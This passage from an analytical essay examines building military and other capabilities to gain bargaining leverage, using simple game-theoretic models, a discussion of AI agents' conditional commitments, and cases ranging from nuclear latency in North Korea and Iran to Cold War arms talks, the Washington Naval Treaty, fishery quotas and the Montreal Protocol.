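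One remedy is to bargain over the build-up instead of its consequences. If North agreed to stop at 40 percent, both sides could do better than if South acted. South could get up to 6.4, and North would get at least 3.6 instead of 2. But this works only if South can see that North has stopped, and North can't resume building before South can respond.

### When South can't see the build-up

*Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, *International Organization*, 2014) considers shifts in power that states choose to bring about by arming. If South can see North building and would respond by attacking, North has little reason to start. The situation is more dangerous if North can hide its building, because North is then tempted to try, and South may attack even when North has built nothing.

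The stream example can show both effects. Suppose North can build in secret at a cost of 1.8 and can then force a 70 percent share if South doesn't act first. If North doesn't build and South doesn't act, they split the surplus, so South gets 7 and North gets 3. If South acts, South gets 6 and North gets 2, minus the 1.8 if North has built.

When South can see the programme, North doesn't build, and South ends up with 7 and North with 3. When South can't see the programme, North may build without South knowing. If North has built and South waits, South still takes its usual 70 percent of this period's benefit. It gets 0.7 now and 2.7 in later periods, or 3.4 in total. Waiting and acting are equally good for South when the chance that North has built is about 28 percent. North is indifferent between building and not building when South acts half the time.

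In this equilibrium, North has built nothing in 72 percent of the cases where South attacks. South gets 6 on average and North gets 2.5, both less than when South can see whether North has built. In the earlier example of hidden building, secrecy did not hurt North because South could only make an offer. Here South can attack on suspicion, and North would give up as much as 0.5 of its payoff for a way to prove that it has not built.

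Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq, which followed suspicions about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The invasion illustrates a mistaken attack well, but one case can't show how often uncertainty about arming is the decisive reason for a war.

### Giving the capability up

A *bargaining chip* is a capability that its owner offers to give up in exchange for concessions. For the offer to work, South must believe that North would keep the weapon if there were no deal and give it up if there were. Each belief is easy to create alone, but the steps that strengthen one often weaken the other.

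Let v be the weapon's value to North if the talks fail, after running costs but ignoring what North has already spent to build it. Let h be the harm the weapon would do to South. Without a deal, North keeps the weapon only if v is above zero, and it gives the weapon up only for more than v. South will pay at most h. If v is between zero and h and they split the surplus equally, the price is (v + h)/2. The table uses h = 0.5 and a building cost of 0.25.

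| Value of keeping the weapon (v) | What happens | North's net gain from having built |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | North would scrap it anyway, so South pays nothing | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | South pays 0.30 and North scraps it | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | South pays 0.45 and North scraps it | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | North keeps it | +0.35 |

Only the second row describes a pure bargaining chip, a weapon that is worth keeping once built but was not worth building for its own sake. The weapons in the last two rows would have been worth building even without talks. A pure chip works because North has already borne the building cost when South decides whether to pay. If South could commit in advance never to pay for such weapons, North would not build this one, and South would save 0.30.

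South may not know which row applies. Suppose keeping the weapon is worth either −0.1 or 0.4 to North, and South makes a single offer. If South pays 0.4, it removes the weapon for certain and gains 0.1. Offering nothing gains it 0.5, but only if North is bluffing and would scrap the weapon anyway. South therefore does better to offer nothing if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above 20 percent.

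North can make it less plausible that it is bluffing by planning its forces around the weapon, training officers to use it and placing factories in regions that come to depend on them. These steps raise v, which improves North's terms up to a point, but if v passes 0.5, no deal is possible. The officers and regions may also resist giving up the weapon, even if the government originally intended to. A negotiator who has called the weapon indispensable will need a reason to part with it. Schelling suggested that the other side can help by offering an interpretation that makes the concession consistent with the negotiator's earlier statements.

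Giving up a weapon also has to last for the other side to pay much for it. If the weapon in the second row harms South by 0.05 in each period, the total harm at the earlier discount factor is 0.5. If North keeps its designs and engineers and could rebuild after two periods, scrapping the weapon spares South only 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, and South won't pay 0.30 for that. This ability to rebuild, called latency, makes many technologies hard to trade away, since destroying equipment does not destroy the knowledge of how to make it.

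South could instead pay 0.03 in every period in which the weapon stays scrapped, for a total worth of 0.30. North would lose these payments if it rebuilt, and keeping the weapon is worth only 0.01 a period, so it has no reason to rebuild. North's ability to rebuild now gives South a reason to keep paying, because if the weapon were gone for good, South could take the benefit and stop. Some latency can therefore support the exchange, provided that South would notice rebuilding quickly and North couldn't gain a decisive advantage before South responded.

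### Conditional commitments and disclosure

The owner of a weapon meant as a bargaining chip wants to commit to keeping it if there is no deal and giving it up if there is one. A developer's pledge to pause if its rivals pause is also conditional. People can write such conditions into contracts, but rivals may have no court to enforce them.

Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, DiGiovanni suggests that AI agents might make conditional commitments that humans cannot. In his bargaining model, each agent commits to a program that can take the other's program into account. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept this, and otherwise insist on at least half. This lets two agents avoid some of the clashes that occur when people send letters committing to fixed demands.

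Such programs can still clash. An agent that isn't ready to commit may fear that the other will use the delay to commit to a high demand. It might then cut itself off from learning of that demand, hoping to show that the demand cannot influence it. Schelling saw the same advantage for a person known to be unable to receive messages. But the other agent can do this too, and both may end up committed to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will correctly predict each other or settle on an equilibrium.

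In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton add a device that lets agents disclose private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the agents can then reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

This could help with the inspection problem. In the earlier example, a strong North refused a treaty because South could have used the inspectors' findings against it. If South could first bind itself not to exploit the findings, North would let the inspectors in, and South would get 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it gets without a treaty.

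For this to work, North must be able to check South's commitment before revealing anything, and South must be unable to change it afterwards. South must also be able to tell that the information is true, since a weak North could otherwise claim to have a weapon it does not have. These requirements are hard for states to meet, because a government cannot make its generals forget what they have learned, and a later government can repeal a law that forbids them to use it.

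AI agents might have better tools for making commitments. DiGiovanni mentions examining a model's internal workings to verify its commitments, fine-tuning, and handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular approach. He does not assume that agents will be able to make complex commitments or inspect each other's code. He also leaves out the strategic choices of developers, who might retrain or replace an agent after the other side has disclosed its secrets. An AI system's conditional commitment would then be only as reliable as the restrictions on whoever controls the system.

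DiGiovanni expects that adding private information and imperfect credibility would not greatly change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. That may be right for the measures he has in mind, but assuming the same about a bargaining chip would be risky. Whether South pays North to give up its weapon depends on both, because South has to judge what the weapon is worth to North and whether North will keep its promise to give it up.

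## What arms negotiations show about building for leverage

States have sometimes built weapons, or the means to make them, partly to trade them away. Much of the evidence concerns nuclear latency, the ability to produce a nuclear weapon quickly without having one. A state that can enrich uranium, or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, has passed the hardest technical step. It can then offer to stop there in exchange for aid, territory or relief from sanctions.

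### How much latency gives leverage

The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a fairly small nuclear programme makes the best bargaining chip. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), he describes a "sweet spot" between too little latency, meaning the capacity to build a bomb, and too much. A state with too little can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while a state with too much has trouble convincing others that it will stop. In an interview with the NPS Foundation, he compares the resulting leverage to an upside-down U.

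South Korea was at the low end of nuclear capability in 1975, when it tried to keep the United States from reducing its military role in Asia. It had contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant, but no working plant. The United States threatened to end the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the French contract.

A state that could make a bomb within weeks has to accept deeper cuts and closer inspection, because its rival would have little time to respond to cheating. Scientists, officers and politicians who depend on the programme may also resist giving it up.

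Volpe's dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), which preceded the article, includes only states that had enrichment or reprocessing technology and explicitly tied their nuclear plans to a demand. He lists seven: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. He studies Japan, North Korea and Iran in detail because together they cover every combination of moderate or severe threat and strong or weak promise. His later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), adds a full study of West Germany, according to New Books Network's summary. The table shows how the dissertation classifies eleven episodes.

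| | Strong promise of restraint | Weak promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | Concessions: Italy (1960s), West Germany (1969), Japan (1972), North Korea (1994), Libya (2003) | Stalemate: Japan (1964), North Korea (1993), Iran (2005) |
| Severe threat | A costly, temporary deal: Iran (2013) | Sanctions: North Korea (2006), Iran (2009) |

All six strong promises led to a deal, and none of the five weak ones did. The size of the threat seems to matter less, since five of eight moderate threats and one of three severe ones succeeded. The table covers only six countries, so these proportions are weak evidence of how the next state would fare. A promise is also hard to judge separately from its result. In Volpe's theory, the target government decides whether a promise is strong enough, so any promise it accepted is likely to look strong in hindsight.

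Pakistan is on Volpe's list but not in the table. It offered the Carter and Reagan administrations nuclear restraint in return for military aid, and it was producing significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium by 1985. The United States also wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it is hard to say how much of the aid was due to the nuclear programme.

Japan fits the theory better. In 1957, before it had the technology, Japan tried to use the nuclear threat and failed. In the 1960s its leaders linked their nuclear plans to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War, and Japan got the island back in 1972. But the United States also wanted to keep its bases and a friendly government in Tokyo, and protests on Okinawa were making American rule harder to sustain. Japan later expanded its nuclear industry without losing American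 trust. It depended on foreign suppliers, who could have done great damage to its economy if it had built a bomb.

### North Korea's move from a deal to an arsenal

North Korea started its reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and had a large reprocessing plant there by 1991. In 1993 its diplomats offered to give up the programme for economic and political concessions. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.

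North Korea's weakness helped it get this deal. It had just lost its supply of cheap Soviet energy, so Washington could hurt it by stopping the oil, which made North Korea's promise more believable. But the freeze still let North Korea develop other parts of a nuclear force, including long-range missiles, and the country secretly worked on enriching uranium. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment.

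North Korea then restarted its plutonium plants and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. It now had far more to trade than in 1994, but the United States responded with sanctions. In 2007, the United States offered rewards only in stages, as North Korea disabled its plants. North Korea took some of the early steps and then stopped.

Volpe considers two explanations, both of which fit the events up to 2008. North Korea's leadership may always have wanted the bomb and used the talks to gain money and time, as several American officials told him. That would be a serious problem for his theory, because North Korea would never have been willing to trade the programme away. Alternatively, the leadership may have been willing to trade it at first, until too many powerful people depended on it.

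At the 2019 Hanoi summit, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex if the United States lifted most of the sanctions, and President Trump refused. In 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces, and Kim declared that the country would never give them up. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. The country has since said it might talk to Washington if disarmament is not on the agenda. Its arsenal may well protect it from attack, but it is no longer willing to trade the weapons away in negotiations.

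### Iran before and after the 2015 agreement

Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz became public in 2002. Over the next three years Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, which wanted it to give up enrichment altogether. In 2005 Iran proposed a plan starting with about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the Europeans turned it down. Iran began enriching in 2006 and kept adding centrifuges.

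Ten years after the failed proposal, the United States and five other powers agreed to let Iran run up to 5,060 centrifuges. The table compares Iran's capacity before the 2015 agreement, under it, and just before the attacks of June 2025.

| | Before the agreement | Limit under the agreement | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | No complete inventory |
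| Highest enrichment | 20% (until early 2014) | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
| Time to make enough material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | About a year | Probably less than a week |

(The first two weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and the third is for uranium alone.)

Iran's build-up therefore seems to have led the other powers to accept enrichment on Iranian soil, which they had resisted when Iran had hardly any centrifuges. But the build-up also brought years of severe sanctions, and Iran had to dismantle most of what it had built. A new president who wanted better relations with the West also took office in 2013, which may have made Iran's promise easier to believe.

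The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Volpe's theory mostly concerns whether the state with the nuclear programme will keep its promise, but here the other side broke the deal. Libya also faced hostile action after making concessions. It gave up its centrifuges in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

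From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, partly to put pressure on Washington to lift the sanctions again. This second build-up brought no new agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and European governments reimposed United Nations sanctions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

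Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June. But The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the memorandum soon broke down over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

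In early December 2026, a nuclear agreement between the United States and Iran looked remote. Iran had ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026). It also refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war was definitively over (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). On 1 December, President Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement (National Herald, *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*). Qatar was still trying to restart the talks.

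Nobody outside Iran can confirm where its uranium is. The missing stock includes 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In October the head of the IAEA said the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. In November the agency reported regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the 60 percent material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the agency is presumably worried that Iran may be moving uranium towards a nearby enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited. According to The Business Times's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Washington has offered a $20 million reward for information about the programme.

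This uncertainty might still give Iran some leverage, because bombing cannot reliably destroy uranium that nobody can find. But it could equally lead to another attack. The failure to reach a deal may also strengthen those in Iran who want a weapon. Al-Sharif notes in *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course* that the Iranian parliament took up a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the UN Security Council.

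Iran's second build-up only partly explains the attacks. Israel had long wanted to destroy the programme, and Iran's regional allies had been badly weakened by 2025. But both attacking governments gave the programme as a main reason, and that reason would have been weaker if Iran had still been a year from enough material for a bomb.

### Safeguard and the first strategic arms treaty

During the Cold War, American officials openly defended some new weapons as bargaining chips. The best-known case is Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant to protect American missile silos from Soviet missiles. President Nixon announced it in March 1969, and it survived in the Senate that August by a single vote. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union opened in November. As opposition continued in Congress, the administration increasingly argued that the United States needed Safeguard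 to have something to trade.

The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

Safeguard, the American missile defence system, probably helped to link limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. In December 1970 the Soviet side proposed a treaty on missile defence alone, which suggests that it wanted to stop Safeguard. Washington refused to limit defences unless the Soviet Union also accepted limits on offensive missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on both. Without a defence programme of its own to limit, the United States would have had less to offer in exchange for the freeze on offensive missiles.

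But the concession was modest. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers, including those under construction, against 1,054 for the United States. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the Americans were ahead. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to limit defences, which were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. It had agreed in 1968 to hold talks, before Safeguard existed, though the United States was already planning an earlier system, Sentinel. There is therefore better evidence that Safeguard affected the offensive freeze than that it affected the missile-defence treaty.

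Safeguard was close to a pure bargaining chip, since it had little value to the United States without a deal. The army finished one site, in North Dakota, and declared it fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to shut it down the next day.

### A chip that became permanent

Long-range cruise missiles had a different history. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, who led American policy on the talks, supported developing them partly as something to trade in the next round. The military services had shown little enthusiasm at first, but within a few years the missiles had become much more accurate, and the Pentagon resisted giving them up. The air force began deploying an air-launched version in 1982 and still has nuclear cruise missiles.

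Robert Bresler and Robert Gray's *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977) examines the use of bargaining chips in the SALT negotiations. The air-launched cruise missile was one bargaining chip that became too valuable to its owner to trade.

### NATO's missiles and the 1987 treaty

A ground-launched version of the cruise missile did become a successful bargaining chip. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO made what it called a dual-track decision. It would station 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe from late 1983, and meanwhile offer talks on limiting such weapons.

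The plan made both the threat and the offer public four years in advance. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union rejected this, and in late 1982 it offered to cut its missiles in Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had between them, if NATO deployed none.

NATO began its deployment in November 1983 despite huge protests, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. The talks resumed in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

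The case for the build-up is stronger here than for Safeguard. No Soviet offer before the deployment came close to zero missiles, and without its own missiles NATO would have had nothing comparable to give up. The Pershing II also seriously threatened Soviet commanders because it could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

However, the deployment at first ended the talks, and the treaty came four years later. In between, Gorbachev came to power and wanted to reduce military spending and Western hostility. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without requiring an equal cut in return. He might therefore have reduced the SS-20s even if NATO had deployed nothing, though perhaps not to zero. The treaty took the form of a trade largely because NATO had deployed missiles of its own, and it came in 1987 probably because the Soviet leadership had changed.

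The Soviet build-up of SS-20 missiles backfired. It gave NATO a reason to deploy missiles that could strike Soviet territory quickly, and the Soviet Union then gave up its SS-20s to get NATO's missiles removed.

### Do states with more nuclear weapons win?

Case studies like these cannot show how often superiority works. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that reached opposite conclusions. They were among the most widely discussed of their kind, according to *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), a commentary from the think tank CNAS.

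Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argued that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war and would therefore take greater risks. By the same reasoning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes it, the weaker state has more reason to back down. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig estimated that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

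Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), instead studied explicit demands backed by a military threat. They argued that such threats work when the state making them could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in about 20 percent of their threats, compared with about 32 percent for other states. A much larger arsenal than the target's did not improve the odds of success.

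| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 52 observations from 20 nuclear crises, 1945–2001 | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 |
| Who was involved | Nuclear-armed states on both sides | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Measure of success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target gave in to the demand |
| Main result | Superior states won more often | Nuclear weapons brought no advantage |

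The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Kroenig's data, a state that only wants to keep what it has can win a crisis by standing firm, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to make another state change its behaviour. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, regard this difference between deterring an act and compelling one as the main weakness in the case for superiority, because weapons suited to deterring may not be suited to compelling. A party that builds before talks usually wants concessions, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is closer to its situation.

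Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it appears. South Asian Voices notes that the 52 observations come from 20 crises, and each pair of opponents counts twice, once from each side. If one side wins, the other usually loses, so the second observation adds little information. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and called the finding "extremely unrobust", because the result depended heavily on how they classified the cases and which statistical model they used. They found better support for the importance of a force that could survive an attack and strike back.

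Counting wins and losses also leaves out the terms of a settlement. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. Kroenig counts this as an American victory, but the United States also secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

Both studies compare the weapons that states already had when a crisis or threat began, so neither measures the effect of deciding to build before a negotiation. A large arsenal could reflect a strong economy or a long-standing rivalry, and either might affect the outcome even if the extra warheads made no difference.

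### The cases that are missing

All this evidence also has a selection problem, because the data include only disputes that became visible in a certain way. They miss build-ups that worked so well that no dispute appeared. For example, if South would have demanded a province but drops the idea after seeing North's new weapons, there is no crisis to count.

Suppose 100 disputes arise between North and South. When they are equally armed, South resists every time and North gets its way in 40. Once North builds a large lead, South gives in on 60 disputes before North makes any threat, and resists on the 40 that matter most to it. North wins 10 of those. Its success rate in the recorded disputes falls from 40 to 25 percent, even though it now gets its way 70 times instead of 40. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result could in principle hide an effect of this kind. The bias could also go the other way if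 a lead made North reckless and drew it into disputes it would otherwise have avoided. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* therefore examines whether superiority affects which crises begin.

Failed build-ups can also be missing from the cases studied. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country could use it to bargain. Iraq later produced small amounts of weapons-usable material, but Volpe leaves Iraq out because Saddam Hussein did not offer restraint in exchange for anything. He excludes Argentina and Brazil for a similar reason. These exclusions make sense for a theory of how a state on the threshold of a bomb should bargain, but they make the cases much less useful for judging whether a state should try to reach that threshold.

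For example, suppose ten states start nuclear programmes to gain leverage. Rivals stop six of them by force or pressure. The other four reach the threshold, and three of those win concessions. A study of states that reached the threshold would find a success rate of 75 percent, but the relevant rate for a government deciding whether to start is 30 percent, because only three of the ten states that started won concessions.

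Build-ups that prevent talks are especially hard to find. If South refuses to negotiate because North's lead makes any treaty look dangerous, there may be no record of what South would otherwise have accepted. Quiet successes can also stay hidden for decades. Japan's prime minister raised the link between nuclear restraint and Okinawa in private, and Volpe had to use archives and interviews to reconstruct how such bargains worked.

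## How membership rules and baselines reward earlier building

In most of the arms talks above, weapons gave a state leverage because of what would happen without a deal. Capability can also affect what a party gets under a deal. An agreement may set each party's quota by what it already owns, or give full membership only to states that have met some requirement. A party that expects such a rule has a reason to build even if failed talks would leave everyone with nothing.

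### What an expected rule does

Suppose again that the treaty is worth 1 and each unit of capability costs 1. The drafters divide a part w in proportion to the two sides' stocks and split the rest equally. With stocks of a and b, North's share is

w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w)/2.

This is the baseline formula with w in place of D, where D is the value that survives if talks fail. Each side therefore builds w/4 instead of D/4. With w = 0.8, each builds 0.2 and still gets only half the treaty.

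Negotiators can do little about D, which depends on how destructive a failure would be, but they choose w. They can therefore create a race that the underlying dispute would not have caused. If D is zero, nobody builds in the baseline, but a rule with w = 0.8 restores the full 0.2.

The rule can lead parties to build before anyone has written a draft treaty, even if they aren't certain the treaty will use it. If they see an even chance that it will, and otherwise expect equal shares, each builds 0.1, half as much as if they were certain.

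The waste grows with the number of parties. When n similar parties compete, each builds w(n − 1)/n². Two parties together use up half of w, and ten use up 90 percent.

### A cut-off date for nuclear tests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses a threshold instead of a proportion. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

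Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear activities. The five promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty doesn't require them to forgo nuclear weapons or accept inspections. Once they are members, each of them can also block any amendment. An amendment also needs the votes of the treaty members on the IAEA's board, and the agency's statute reserves some board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so civil capability brings some influence too.

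A threshold rewards only states that can reach it in time. If recognised status were worth 0.3, a state that needed to spend another 0.2 on a test would gain by hurrying, while one that needed to spend 0.5 would not. But the treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cut-off, too late for any government to act on that date.

China first tested a nuclear device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. The negotiators had not yet settled the definition, so China was not testing in order to qualify, and it joined the treaty only in 1992. India had a plant for extracting plutonium by 1965 but did not explode its first device until May 1974. It could join only by giving up its weapons or by persuading all five recognised states to amend the treaty, and it has not joined.

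The cut-off removed one reason to build, the hope of recognised status, but India had others. It tested again in 1998. Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules on nuclear exports, exempted it from the usual requirement to allow inspections at all its nuclear sites, which gave India part of what the treaty had denied it. Israel's case shows that the choice of measure matters as well as the date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Israel is commonly believed to have had working weapons before the treaty opened for signature. A secret arsenal would not have earned it recognised status, because the treaty's definition requires an explosion.

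### Unfinished battleships in 1921

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to the formula. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and set American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram to Tokyo from the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, explains the method. His experts had measured existing fleets and added ships under construction in proportion to the work completed, so a half-finished ship counted for half its tonnage.

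Hughes wrote that Japan would have received about half the American tonnage on a strict count, and he was offering 60 percent. Japan wanted slightly more because of its geographical position. Hughes refused to set shares by national need because he thought doing so would restart competitive building.

Counting unfinished ships helped the United States, because Britain had the larger finished fleet. Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that the treaty required the Americans to scrap 15 ships on which they had already spent $332 million. That spending probably helped the United States win parity with Britain. But Congress had authorised the ships in 1916, so they are poor evidence that anyone built ships to get a better ratio.

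The ratio reflected what each power could build next as well as what it had already built. Hansard (1922) records a ministerial estimate that without the treaty the United States would have 41 capital ships of fighting value, while Britain and Japan would have 23 each. Britain could not easily afford another building race.

The hardest argument was over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes's opening plan listed it among the unfinished ships to scrap. Japan replied that it had commissioned *Mutsu* on 24 October 1921, 19 days before the conference opened, and refused to give it up. The date alone does not show that Japan rushed the ship, which was late by the British government's February estimate that it would be ready by the middle of the year (Hansard, 1921).

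The talks deadlocked on 30 November. Under the settlement two weeks later, Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the *Settsu*, as the press report *Smaller Navies* describes. Hughes then insisted on compensation, because *Mutsu* would give Japan two modern ships built using the lessons of the 1916 battle of Jutland. The United States finished two more battleships and scrapped two old ones. Britain was allowed to build two new ships and agreed to scrap four old ones once the new ones were ready. Japan's rivals gained four modern ships between them, and the ratio stayed the same.

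Britain had prepared more cheaply, by formally ordering four very large capital ships a few weeks before the conference. The naval history site Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain meant them only as bargaining counters, since the Treasury did not intend to pay for them. Such orders could add almost nothing to a count based on completed work, but they appeared in the list of tonnage Britain was giving up, which made its sacrifice look larger. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, also tried to keep two of the four but had to settle for smaller ships.

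The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have. Navies kept building cruisers, and the next dispute over ratios was about those ships. Japan came to resent its fixed share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Its delegates walked out of new talks in London on 15 January 1936, as the US Naval Institute recounts.

### Catch records and baseline years

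The incentive to build up a record is clearest in fisheries. Governments that limit the total catch and divide it among boats often base each boat's share on its catch in earlier years. When owners expect this, they fish harder than they otherwise would, and some enter a fishery mainly to establish a record. The extra fishing wastes fuel and equipment and depletes the fish that the quotas are supposed to protect. In terms of the formula, the competition reduces the total as well as using up part of it.

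Regulators have learned to set early cut-off dates for the catches that count towards fishing shares. Alaska's halibut programme started in 1995 but based shares on each owner's best five years of catches between 1984 and 1990. American regulators also publish "control dates" to warn owners that later catches may not count.

States can also build a record. Iceland's mackerel catch rose from almost nothing in 2005 to more than 100,000 tonnes in 2008, and the Faroe Islands also greatly increased theirs. The European Union and Norway objected, but in 2014 they agreed to give the Faroes 12.6 percent of the catch, more than double their earlier share. Iceland did not join the deal. The fish had also moved north-west into Icelandic and Faroese waters, so the larger catches were not just a bargaining tactic.

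The Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, measured cuts in industrial gases called CFCs against each country's use and production in 1986, so producing more after signing couldn't raise the baseline. A company that guessed the baseline year in advance could have gained by producing more in 1986, but that would have been risky.

Like the unfinished battleship, unfinished factories could count under the protocol. A country could add their output to its baseline if it had started or contracted for them before the signing, its national plans already provided for them, and it finished them by the end of 1990. This suited the Soviet Union, which worked to five-year plans.

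The protocol used later baselines for developing countries. Their limit on CFCs depended on their average use from 1995 to 1997, which was still in the future when the parties chose those years. In 2007 the parties did much the same for HCFCs, a group of substitute gases, by choosing 2009 and 2010. Higher use in the baseline years would mean a higher limit afterwards. For CFCs, the protocol reduced the incentive to use more by also capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. Growing economies would have used more of these gases anyway, so it is hard to know how much any country inflated its baseline.

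### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to stop parties from building capability just to improve their record is to ignore capability and divide everything equally. But a strong party may then refuse to join. In the earlier example with stocks of 0.15 and 0.05 and D = 0.8, North can expect 0.6 without an agreement, so it will reject any rule that gives it less.

| Rule for dividing the treaty | North's share | Does North join? | What each side builds if it expects the rule from the start |
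|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| Half by current stocks (w = 0.5) | 0.625 | Yes | 0.125 |
| Four fifths by current stocks (w = 0.8) | 0.70 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Half by stocks at a date already past | 0.625 | Yes | 0 |

(The last column covers only building for a larger share under the rule.)

A cut-off in the past can therefore satisfy North without rewarding new weapons, if neither side anticipated the date and it isn't too far back. If both sides held 0.05 on the chosen date, North would get only half and would stay out. Similarly, a nuclear cut-off of 1 January 1964 would have denied China recognised status.

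A past baseline date also becomes less acceptable as stocks change. If North goes on to build 0.25 while South stays at 0.05, North can expect about 0.67 without a treaty, which is more than the 0.625 it would get under the rule. Building after the cut-off doesn't raise North's share under the rule, but North may still build so that it can refuse the rule. Once parties have seen one agreement reward past capability, they may also build early in case the next one does too.

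Shares based on need have the same participation problem as equal shares. They can also shift the competition to arguments about what counts as need, which was Hughes's objection to Japan's claim. They work better when the parties can measure need by something hard to manipulate, such as population.

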